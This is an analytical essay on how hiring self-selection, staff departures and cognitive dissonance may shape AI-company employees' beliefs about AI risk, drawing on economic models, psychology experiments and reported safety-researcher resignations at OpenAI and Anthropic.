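People's estimates of the overall risk from AI could correlate positively or negatively with how much they think a careful company reduces it. Someone who thinks such a company removes a tenth of the danger will credit it with a reduction of 3 percentage points if they put the risk at 30%, but only half a point if they put it at 5%. That reasoning makes the correlation positive. But many people with high estimates think nobody knows how to control very powerful AI, so they believe another developer at the frontier mainly makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. If that view is common among the worried, the correlation is negative. It can also differ between companies, because the same worried researcher may think one employer helps and another does harm.

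The direction of self-selection is much clearer for beliefs about how much difference a company makes to world risk. Suppose a company has no effect on that risk, and the pool is right about this on average, but individual beliefs about its benefit have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the more favourable half joins, the joiners believe on average that the company lowers world risk by 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 points, while those who stay away believe it raises the risk by the same amount. If only the most favourable tenth joins, the staff's average belief is a benefit of 5.3 points. A company that does no good can therefore end up with staff who believe it lowers risk, even though they all formed their opinions honestly.

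The staff will always rate the benefit higher than the pool does. Whether they rate it too high depends on how accurate the pool is. If the company lowers world risk by 3 points and the pool's average estimate is zero, joiners who estimate 2.4 points are closer to the truth than the people who criticise them for joining.

In the model, when half the pool joins, the standard deviation of beliefs about the benefit falls from 3 points to 1.8 among the staff, while that of beliefs about world risk falls only from 10 points to 9.7. Colleagues should therefore largely agree that their employer helps, but disagree about p(doom) almost as much as people elsewhere do. A survey could test this prediction. The model would be wrong for a company whose staff agreed closely on p(doom) but argued about whether the company should exist.

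The formula also applies to the risk from a company's own models. People who believe a company is beneficial probably tend to think its models are comparatively safe. If so, new staff already have a low estimate of that risk when they join, before colleagues or company shares can influence them.

### Optimism from choosing

The economist Van den Steen (2004) described this mechanism in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, which showed that rational people with different starting beliefs tend to overestimate their own chances of success. They choose the action they think is most likely to succeed, so they are more likely to choose one whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate.

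The same thing happens when someone compares job offers. An engineer has offers from three companies that are equally good for the world. She judges each one separately, with random errors whose standard deviation is 3 points of world risk, and accepts the offer from the company that looks best. On average, her estimate for the company she chooses is 2.5 points too favourable. Other engineers make different errors and choose differently, so each company fills up with people who think it is the best of the three. A commenter on Kovarik's post found it worrying that so many people at so many AI companies believe their own would use its power better than whichever company replaced it. They can't all be right, but this pattern can arise even if none of them reasoned badly.

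Van den Steen derived several further biases from the same starting point. People will attribute success to their own choice of action and failure to outside causes, and they will overestimate how precise their estimates are and how much control they have over the outcome. Staff who joined a company for its safety work might therefore credit a good safety result to the company's care and blame a bad one on pressure from competitors. Explaining away a bad result like this would keep it from raising the estimate of own-model risk as much as it should.

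The highest of three uncertain estimates is probably too high, so the engineer should lower it before relying on it. In Van den Steen's model people don't make this correction, because they openly disagree and each thinks the others started from the wrong beliefs. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, examines the more ordinary possibility that people don't notice the problem. In its four studies, students and managers behaved as if they were unaware that overestimating an option makes a person more likely to choose it, and they were too optimistic about what they chose.

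On this account, people already overestimate the option they will choose before they choose it. Motivated reasoning would typically raise the estimate afterwards, once they have a choice to defend. If an Anthropic employee thinks too highly of Anthropic, either could be the cause, and only a record of their views from before they accepted the offer could show which.

### Mission and conscience

People choose jobs by what they care about as well as by what they believe. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, modelled workers who benefit from a project's success beyond their pay if they share the employer's mission. Their examples include doctors committed to saving lives and researchers committed to advancing knowledge. The employer can't observe effort directly, so it offers a bonus for success. When workers have no attractive alternative, the best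 bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to the worker. Effort equals the bonus plus what success is worth to the worker.

If success is worth 0.5 to the employer, the model gives results like these:

| Worker | Worker's own valuation of success | Best bonus | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the mission | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Has a somewhat different mission | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
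| Cares only about money | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Workers who share an employer's mission work harder for smaller bonuses than those who don't, so the employer has a commercial reason to look for them. AI researchers have attractive alternatives, and in the model, the bonus for such workers is the market level minus a discount for their motivation. A mission-driven researcher can therefore be very highly paid and still cost less than an indifferent one, so high pay at AI companies doesn't show that the mission is a pretence.

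Besley and Ghatak also found that an organisation whose workers all share one mission becomes conservative and hard to redirect. A safety-branded company that hires people for the mission of making AI safer by building it could expect resistance if it dropped the safety work for profit or if its leaders concluded that it should stop building.

People sort in the opposite direction when they think the work is wrong. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) combined Swiss wage data with ratings of how immoral people considered various industries, including tobacco and weapons. In their first set of industries, a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived immorality was associated with 14.8% higher hourly pay, after controlling for differences between workers, jobs and industries. In a second set, chosen by research assistants unfamiliar with the hypothesis,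 the premium was 7.4% or 9.1%, depending on who rated the industries. Industries differ in many ways that such data don't capture, so they also ran laboratory experiments.

In one experiment, researchers first measured how readily participants would lie for money when the lie could hurt another person and reduce a donation for malaria treatment. The same participants then competed for work in a small labour market. In one version, the job was to give a client honest advice. In the other, it was to recommend an option that would cost both the client and the malaria fund money, while stating in writing that it was best for both. Participants who had shown less concern about acting immorally found work more often, but only when the job was dishonest.

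The second experiment closely matches the situation in the counterfactual argument. Schneider and colleagues fixed the number of jobs in advance, so refusing the harmful job could not reduce the number of people doing it. Workers who took it could pay to reduce the harm. Someone who cared only about results should have been as willing to take this job as a beneficial one that offered the same scope for doing good. Morally motivated participants were still reluctant to take the harmful job. They seem to have wanted to avoid doing harmful work themselves, or to be seen avoiding it, which is a different aim from reducing harm.

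This matters for the correlation in the two-belief model. If people who are very worried about AI also think that building it is wrong, many of them will stay away even if they accept that someone less careful will take their place. The worried people who do join will be unusually willing to judge a job by its results. At a company whose work looks admirable, moral views should attract people instead. Schneider and colleagues cite an experiment by Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) in which a firm that advertised its work as socially oriented drew substantially more applicants.

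The experiments don't show that frontier AI companies attract callous people, since the participants were playing for small sums and opinion is more divided about AI companies than about cigarette makers. Contrary to expectations, people in the harmful job also reduced the harm more often than people in the beneficial job increased the benefit. Schneider and colleagues offer only tentative explanations, such as that the harmful job's higher pay left people with more money to be generous with.

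### An account from OpenAI

OpenAI researcher Leo Gao replied to Kovarik's post with a list of guesses about OpenAI. He thought selective hiring was "very real" and gave as evidence that many people who worry about existential risk refuse to join. These people are selecting themselves out, but the effect on the average beliefs of the staff is the same as if the company had rejected them. In the two-belief model, this suggests a negative correlation for OpenAI.

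Gao also guessed that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't take extinction from AGI seriously, and that probably a majority don't really take AGI itself seriously. This seems to conflict with the interview remark that "deep believers" leave academia for the companies. Both could be true if the believers are concentrated in research, while most of the growth in staff has been among people who build products, sell them and run the servers.

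Another commenter called the situation insane, given that the heads of the labs say publicly that their technology could cause extinction. Gao found it fairly normal, and asked whether the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. "For most people in the world, their job is just a job", Gao wrote, and they care about their pay, their colleagues and their families without needing to settle deep disagreements at work. A reader replied that the comparison fails because OpenAI did not start out indifferent. The reader argued that a company in effect filters against worried people if its signals on safety discourage them from applying and those already inside feel sidelined and leave. This explanation makes the company more responsible for the outcome than Gao's does, but under either one, a survey would show a workforce less worried than the people who might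 have joined it.

If Gao is right about motives, the selection formulas apply to only part of the staff. Suppose 30% of recruits join because they believe in the company's benefit, and the other 70% join for reasons unrelated to risk, such as interesting work or money. The shift in mean world risk then falls from 2.4 points to 0.7, and so does the average overrating of the company's benefit. Gao did say that people "absolutely" use the counterfactual argument to justify their work, but it may have played no part in their decision to join.

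This is one employee's impression, which Gao labelled a guess. Gao is among the more worried people at OpenAI and may have a high standard for what counts as taking extinction seriously. A colleague who puts the risk at 3% and rarely thinks about it might seem unconcerned to Gao, yet 3% is close to the median estimate among AI researchers. The 330 OpenAI signatures on the Pacing the Frontier letter are consistent with Gao's view that a minority of staff are concerned, but they can't confirm it, because not signing is weak evidence of what an employee believes.

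### An account from someone joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith fits the positive version of the correlation, since his estimate of world risk is high and he views Anthropic favourably. When he wrote about moving to Anthropic in November 2025, he had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, where he wrote long studies of how AI systems might seek power or deceive their developers.

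His main reason for joining was the chance to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. He took seriously the argument that this work matters little because most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, which better instructions won't fix. He thought the work was still worth trying because instructions that a system follows faithfully can also have disastrous results, much AI behavior may not be clearly obedient or disobedient, and his background suited him to the task. He also wanted to see firsthand a process he had been writing about from a distance.

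His doubts take up more of the essay than his reasons. He wrote that Anthropic might already employ too much of the AI safety community's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He more or less accepted that he would add to the problem. He did not think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and he believed that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try. The only justification he found viable for building superintelligence was the counterfactual argument.

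Before his first day at Anthropic, Carlsmith thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the median person there, among both the leaders and the staff. That could be true whether the people who join are more or less worried than AI researchers in general. If the company's median were 8%, for example, it would be well below his own estimate but still above the 5% median among AI researchers.

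He worried that he would absorb his colleagues' views. He had also heard that Anthropic's culture suffers from groupthink and from overconfidence about how far the company would put safety before commercial interests, and said he would judge for himself once he was inside. He considered himself lucky to have published his main views on AI before joining, and others can also compare his later writing with that record. Under the terms he agreed with Anthropic, the company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may write freely about other matters if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If this arrangement failed in practice, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

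Carlsmith's case also exposes a weakness in the two-belief model, because his decision did not depend on company difference. People who think as he does decide whether to join based on how valuable they believe their own contribution would be. Choosing to join should then make them overrate their own usefulness more than their employer's, and they may still judge the company fairly accurately. No one knows how many of his colleagues reason this way. Few people explain a new job at such length, and those who do probably think about it unusually carefully.

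### How the companies recruit

Much less is public about the employers' side. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published anything on how an applicant's views about catastrophic risk affect the chance of an offer. One reader of Kovarik's post asked anyone with inside knowledge whether an applicant's level of concern comes up during hiring and whether it counts for or against them. A company could answer these questions from its own hiring records. For now, the public evidence is advertising, such as Anthropic's recruitment page, which should attract people who find the company's strategy convincing, whatever the interviewers ask.

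Some staff are recruited through effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited time and money. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the movement, has listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic on a board of positions it described as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. In 2023, critics in the AI safety community objected that some of these were ordinary engineering and IT support jobs, and that the board didn't warn applicants about the companies' records. 80,000 Hours replied that a job at a leading AI lab could be the best career step for some readers, even outside safety work. In its longer guidance, it said that a leading but careful AI project could be a huge force for good, but urged readers to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might be a huge force for harm.

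People who come by this route have heard a version of the counterfactual argument and found it good enough to act on. They also come from a different pool, which can raise the staff's average estimate of world risk. If 30% of a company's recruits come from a community whose mean estimate is 30%, and the rest from a field where it is 15%, the staff average will be 19.5% even if beliefs about the company have no effect on who joins. An assumption of 30% for such a community is not unreasonably high, since the audience at the Harvard event on existential risk gave a higher median.

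Employers and applicants can create a shared outlook without meaning to. In *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, Van den Steen (2010) used an economic model to show that shared beliefs arise as firms screen applicants, applicants sort themselves by belief, and employees learn together under a manager's direction. A manager with strong beliefs expects people who share them to make better decisions, and so prefers to hire them. The model predicts a stronger culture where the manager's beliefs are strong and employees make important decisions. Both conditions seem to hold at Anthropic, whose founders agreed with one another before they started the company.

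Successful firms have stronger cultures in Van den Steen's 2010 model, but their success may produce the culture rather than result from it. Anthropic's commercial growth is therefore poor evidence that its staff's shared beliefs are correct.

Fast growth makes it harder for a company to keep a staff with shared beliefs. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year that Gao had been there, and Gao thought this made a splintered culture inevitable. New arrivals from Google or Amazon bring their old habits and gather in what Gao called "little googletowns and amazontowns". Gao also pointed out that hiring is much harder for a company that accepts only people who share its outlook.

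Hiring can quickly dilute the early staff's beliefs about risk. Suppose a company's early staff put world risk at 25% on average, and the company doubles in size every year by hiring people who average 15%. If nobody leaves or changes their mind, the staff average is 20% after one year, 17.5% after two and about 16% after three. Later recruits may also be less strongly selected for their belief in the company. An unproven start-up appeals to a few people who believe in it, perhaps one in a hundred of the pool, while a famous employer with valuable shares might attract half. In the two-belief model, that change alone cuts the selection factor from 2.67 to 0.80.

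Van den Steen found, however, that shared beliefs can survive turnover and are stronger among a firm's more important employees. Dilution may therefore be slowest at the top, where early staff are most likely to have stayed and been promoted. If Anthropic employs 3,500 people, Amodei and the 14 researchers who followed him out of OpenAI make up fewer than one in 200 of them, but they have a far larger share of the influence over what the company says about risk. A survey of all staff could give quite a different picture of the company from a risk report based on senior researchers' judgment, and the senior researchers' estimates would more strongly reflect the original self-selection.

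## Who leaves, and how departures change the average view

Recruitment sets a company's initial mix of beliefs, and departures change it. If worried employees quit more often than others, the staff's average estimate of the risk to the world falls. An outsider who polled the company before and after could easily mistake this for evidence that working there had reassured people.

### The attraction-selection-attrition model

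In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that three processes make the people in an organisation more alike over time. People apply to places that suit them (attraction), employers pick the applicants who suit them (selection), and employees who turn out to be a poor fit leave (attrition). Attrition could therefore keep narrowing a company's range of views long after it hires people.

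There is good evidence that colleagues resemble one another. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that their personalities differed by organisation as well as by industry. But data from a single point in time can't show whether people who didn't fit left or never joined.

The evidence for attrition is much weaker. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* (Bretz and Dreher, 1990) used records from an oil company that gave personality tests to 529 managers, professionals and technical staff soon after hiring them in the 1960s. Over the next 15 years, 355 left. The 174 who stayed had about the same average scores as the whole intake, and their scores varied just as much. The sample was large enough to detect even a very small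 effect. *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* (Denton, 1999) studied 87 bookshop managers. The longest-serving were more alike on three personality scales and less alike on a fourth, but none of these differences was statistically significant. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) tracked several groups over time and concluded that selection does the most to make the members of an organisation alike.

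These studies measured personality, which doesn't include opinions about extinction. Bretz and Dreher suggested looking at attitudes and values instead. Research on political disagreement is more relevant, but its results are mixed. Mendoza College of Business' *Directors who disagree politically with an incoming CEO* describes a study in which such directors were more likely to leave the board. McCombs School of Business' *Political Misfits in the Workplace* describes research on private equity firms by Sekou Bermiss and Rory McDonald, who inferred employees' politics from their donations. They found that conservatives in liberal firms left sooner, but liberals in conservative firms stayed longer than others. Across many studies, Hoffman and Woehr's *A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes* found a weak to moderate link between fitting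 in and staying. It would be reasonable to expect staff who worry about extinction to leave a company that doesn't share their worry somewhat faster than their colleagues, though not all of them would leave.

### How far uneven departures move the average

Suppose a company has 300 worried employees, whose mean estimate of world risk is 25%, and 700 unworried ones, whose mean is 5%. Each year 20% of the worried and 10% of the unworried quit. The company hires nobody, and nobody changes their mind.

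| | Worried staff | Unworried staff | Worried share | Company mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 700 | 30% | 11.0% |
| After one year | 240 | 630 | 28% | 10.5% |
| After two years | 192 | 567 | 25% | 10.1% |
| After three years | 154 | 510 | 23% | 9.6% |

Worried employees quit at twice the rate of everyone else, but over three years this lowers the average level of worry by only 1.4 points, because most worried employees stay in any given year and other employees leave too.

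New hires reduce the fall further if they come in the original mix of 30% worried and 70% unworried. If the company replaces everyone who leaves, its mean is 9.9% after three years and eventually settles at about 8.5%. If it hires enough people to double in size every year, the mean is still 10.7% after three years. At a company growing that fast, the views of new hires matter far more than those of the people who leave.

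A small team can change much more. Suppose a safety team has 30 people, all worried, and 20% leave each year, as before, without being replaced. After three years 15 remain. If the company has 1,500 employees whose mean estimate of world risk is 10%, and the 15 leavers put it at 40%, their departure lowers the company mean to 9.7%, a change that would barely show in a survey of all staff. But anyone relying on the safety team to write a risk report would have half as many people to consult, and they might be the half who were more comfortable with the company.

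### The safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI lost its safety researchers much faster than that. Fortune (2024) reported in May that William Saunders had left earlier in the year and Daniel Kokotajlo in April. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling superintelligence, announced their resignations in May. OpenAI had also reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information, so his exit isn't evidence of a worried employee choosing to leave.

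Kokotajlo gave the best-known estimate of how many safety staff left OpenAI when Goldman (2024) interviewed him for *Exodus at OpenAI*. He thought that about 30 people had been working on the long-term safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained by August. That is a loss of about 47%, most of it within several months, whereas a team of 30 losing 20% a year would lose six people in a year. Those who left included the co-founder John Schulman and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo made the estimate from outside, having already quit in protest, and the count depends on whose work qualifies as AGI safety. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its safety record.

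The stated reasons for leaving were mostly about OpenAI's conduct. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and, according to Nolan (2025), that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time. Kokotajlo believed that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He had been considering leaving before the board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023, and the removal of three safety-focused board members "sort of sealed the deal". He could not speak for everyone who had left, but he saw people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout.

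Miles Brundage also left in October. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he had led and moving its staff to other teams. Some members of Sutskever and Leike's former team had also found similar work elsewhere in the company. Moving staff between teams doesn't change the company's average belief, because the same people still work there. But it can weaken a worried group's influence, because people who used to write joint assessments may each be outnumbered on their new teams.

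The departures did not necessarily make OpenAI's collective judgement worse. Goldman notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li considered the fear of extinction overblown. If they are right, losing the most worried staff brought the company's average view closer to the truth.

### The resignations of 2026

Public exits continued in 2026 and now included Anthropic staff. In February, Mrinank Sharma left the company's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week.

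Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in early September, had researched how to train models and had not worked on a safety team. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were caught in a race to get there first. A month later, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

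Several colleagues, including Evan Hubinger, agreed with Coxon in public and kept their jobs. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree more about Anthropic than about the danger of AI. Coxon wrote that neither employer was acting responsibly, while Hubinger wrote in reply that Anthropic "is trying its best" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). The OpenAI resignations fit this pattern, because the people who left had lost confidence in how the company set its priorities. Departures may therefore filter staff more by what they think of their employer than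 by how dangerous they think AI is.

Departures by critics would strengthen the effect of self-selection at hiring. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 employees believe it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 3 percentage points, while the other 20 believe it raises the risk by 1 point. The average estimate is a reduction of 2.2 points. If half of the 20 critics resign, it rises to 2.6 points. If critics and supporters were equally worried about AI, the average p(doom) would stay the same, so a survey of p(doom) alone would miss the change.

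### Retention and movement between companies

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) published the most recent retention figures that compare the main AI companies. It used LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of recruits were still at each company at the end of their second year. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, on how many researchers and engineers arrive for each one who leaves.

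| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly loss | Arrivals per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 |

The implied yearly loss assumes that people leave at a steady rate. DeepMind's arrivals figure is for the third quarter of 2026, and the others are for 2025. Meta's retention figure covers the whole company because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn page.

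High retention limits how much departures can have changed the average view of a company's staff. Suppose 100 people join Anthropic in the mix from the earlier example, with 30 worried and 70 unworried, and 20 leave within two years. If all 20 came from the worried group, the mean for the remaining recruits would fall from 11% to 7.5%, the lowest it could go. OpenAI would lose 33 of the same 100 recruits, which is enough to remove every worried person and bring the mean down to 5%. Neither extreme is likely, but departures could have changed the average more at OpenAI.

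None of these figures shows that Anthropic's staff stay because they believe in its mission. Anthropic's departure rate is fairly ordinary, since engineers at a dozen large technology companies leave at about 9% a year (SignalFire, 2026). The arrivals figure mainly reflects growth, as Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% for DeepMind's.

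SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Safety is one of several possible reasons for changing companies. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's appeal to the autonomy it gives researchers, flexible working and the popularity of Claude among developers. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) adds the company's commitment to safety and gives the example of Leike, who moved there from OpenAI. The current and former DeepMind staff Nolan interviewed in 2026 spoke of rivals' pay offers, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer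 said that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly asked to build products.

Some worried staff, such as Leike, have moved to a safety-branded company, and some have left the industry. No published data show which is more common. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic and then decided to leave the industry. Sutskever instead co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

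The effect of a departure on average views depends partly on where the person goes. Suppose staff at one company put world risk at 8% on average and staff at a safety-branded rival put it at 15%. If an engineer who puts it at 12% moves from the first company to the second, both averages fall, because the engineer is more worried than the first company's average and less worried than the second's. The average across all staff at the two companies does not change. If the engineer left the industry instead, only the first company's average would fall.

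### What public resignations can show

People who resign publicly are an unrepresentative sample of those who leave. Someone who leaves for better pay has little reason to publish an essay about it, and a worried employee may prefer to leave quietly.

In the first year of the worked example, 60 worried and 70 unworried employees quit. If one in ten of the worried employees who quit announces the reason and none of the others does, the public sees six resignations, all over safety, although most employees who left were not worried. If worry instead had no effect on quitting and 13% of each group left, the public would still see about four resignations, all over safety. A series of public resignations over safety is therefore weak evidence that worried staff leave faster than others. To show that they do, researchers would need to know how many worried staff stayed and the rate at which everyone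 else left.

The attention a post receives is an even poorer guide than the number of posts. Leike's 2024 post was very similar to Coxon's but drew only 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew about 1 million in its first two days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since public hostility to data centres had grown sharply by September 2026.

Employees who agree with the critics and stay are evidence against a strong filter. Hubinger, Marks and Benton show that a person can state these views publicly and still work at Anthropic. More than 1,300 employees across the industry had by then signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. But these cases can't rule out a weaker filter, because in the worked example 80% of worried staff stay each year even though they quit at twice the normal rate. The three who spoke up also work on safety, which gives them a reason to stay that a worried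 engineer on another team may lack.

Marks also wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which is harder to reconcile with attrition. If worried people leave faster, each year's recruits should become less worried on average over time, and the longest-serving staff should be the calmest. However, senior staff are not necessarily the longest-serving, and Marks gave an impression rather than survey results. A company may promote people who think hard about risk, or senior staff may know more about the most capable models. Early employees may also have joined with much higher estimates of the risk than later recruits. In that case, attrition could be lowering the average within each year's intake while the most senior people remain the most worried.

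## Cognitive dissonance and the experiments behind it

A group's average opinion also shifts when its members change their minds. The best-known explanation of why people's beliefs drift towards what they are already doing is cognitive dissonance, a theory the American psychologist Leon Festinger set out in a 1957 book. Psychologists have tested it for almost seventy years, and recent work has weakened two of the most famous pieces of evidence for it.

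### Festinger's theory

Festinger used "cognition" to mean anything a person knows or believes about the world, themselves or their own conduct. Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, call two cognitions inconsistent when they bear on each other and the opposite of one follows from the other. "Follows" is looser here than in logic. We would expect someone who knows that cigarettes kill to avoid smoking, but a smoker who knows this has not contradicted herself.

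Festinger thought the discomfort depends on how much of what a person knows speaks against the conduct in question, with important cognitions counting for more:

strength of dissonance = D ÷ (D + C)

D is the total importance of the cognitions that clash with the conduct, and C is the total importance of those that support it. (He also held that conflicts over important matters hurt more than conflicts over trifles, which the fraction alone does not capture.) Suppose the smoker gives the danger of cancer an importance of 6, and her enjoyment and the calming effect of cigarettes a combined importance of 4. She can reduce the discomfort in several ways:

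| What she does | D | C | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Stops believing that smoking causes cancer | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gives up smoking | 4 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Adds a supporting belief, that smoking keeps her slim | 6 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Plays down the danger, from 6 to 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

A smoker who quits still feels some discomfort, because the pleasures she has lost clash with her decision. Dropping the belief that smoking is harmful would work best in theory, but strong evidence makes that hard. Festinger expected people to change whichever cognition is least resistant to change. People can't undo what they have done, so when a past action clashes with an opinion, the opinion is often easier to change.

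### Two experiments from 1959

Festinger and his student James Carlsmith tested this in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Stanford students spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it again, then another half hour turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 (more than $200 today) to tell the next participant, who was secretly an accomplice, that the task had been enjoyable. Students in a control group were not asked to lie.

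Afterwards an interviewer asked the students to rate how enjoyable the task had really been, from −5 to +5. The control group averaged −0.45, the 20-dollar group −0.05 and the 1-dollar group +1.35. The smaller reward did more to change people's minds, the opposite of what common sense suggests. In Festinger's theory, 20 dollars is a good reason for a small lie, so the lie causes little discomfort. A student who lied for 1 dollar lacks that excuse, but can feel better by deciding that the task was quite interesting.

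Each group had only 20 students, so although the measured gap between the two paid groups was about 0.7 standard deviations, the true gap could plausibly be anything from just above zero to about 1.3. Festinger and Carlsmith also left out 11 of their original 71 students, including some who refused the money or told the accomplice the truth. Those students were probably among the least likely to talk themselves into liking the task.

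In the same year, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills published *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*. They invited 63 college women to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read milder words, and the rest read nothing. All of them then heard a recording of a deliberately dull conversation about mating in animals, which they believed was the group's current meeting. The women who had taken the severe test rated the discussion 97.6 out of 135 on average, compared with 81.8 after the mild test and 80.2 after none.

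An article carried by the Association for Psychological Science expresses the conflict from the participant's point of view: "I'm smart, so how did I end up in this stupid group?" Looking for good points in the group makes that question less painful. Critics suggested that reading the explicit material had made the women hope for livelier meetings later. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson therefore used electric shocks as the initiation in 1966, and again found that people who had suffered more to join liked the group better. No test of this effect appears to be as large as the later test of Festinger and Carlsmith's line of work.

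### The replication in 39 laboratories

In the 1960s researchers began to vary freedom of choice instead of pay. In the usual version, students write an essay in favour of a policy they dislike. The experimenter reminds some of them that they may refuse and tells the others to write. Students who were told they could refuse can't blame the experimenter, so they should feel more dissonance and their opinions should shift further towards the policy.

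Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran the largest test of this prediction in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). They based it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had ten people in each group and found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, enormous for social psychology. They recruited 4,898 students in 19 countries, and reviewers approved the design and main analyses before data collection began. At nearly every university, the policy was a rise in tuition fees. A third group of students, who were also free to refuse, wrote about other topics that the university should look into.

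The students rated their freedom to refuse and their support for the policy from 1 to 9, and their feelings of conflict from 1 to 5:

| Group | Felt free to refuse | Support before | Support after | Felt conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse, argued for the policy | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| Told to write, argued for the policy | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Free to refuse, wrote on other topics | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 | 1.89 |

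The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. The two groups that argued for the policy differed by −0.03 standard deviations in their final support, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The difference in how far students' opinions had moved was 0.02, with an upper confidence limit of 0.11. Earlier reviews of this kind of experiment estimated the average effect at 0.51 or 0.81.

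Students who argued for the policy under free choice moved 1.00 point towards it, compared with 0.47 for those who wrote on other topics, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. So about half of their shift came from writing the essay. The students still strongly opposed the policy, and most would presumably have voted against it both before and after writing.

Vaidis and colleagues also tested the effect of excluding participants who didn't follow the instructions. This removed 11% of the free-choice group and 6% of the group that was told to write, and moved the difference in final support from −0.03 to +0.015. The change is far too small to support the prediction, but it is in the direction critics of such exclusions would expect. In a study of 20 people per group, excluding a few stubborn participants could change the result much more.

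### What dissonance researchers replied

The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students who were told to write still felt moderately free, since their average rating of 4.44 is near the middle of the scale. On this view, both groups changed their minds because both felt dissonance. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using how free each student reported feeling, regardless of what the experimenter had said. Students who had argued for the disliked policy became more favourable to it only if they felt highly free.

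Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer than the replication's low-choice group, yet the researchers had still counted the results as support for the theory. They also pointed out that the reanalysis loses the benefit of random assignment. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel pushed into writing the essay and keep the same opinion afterwards, which would produce the same pattern without any dissonance. Pauer and colleagues' finding is a good reason to run a new experiment with a stronger contrast in felt freedom, but it can't replace that experiment.

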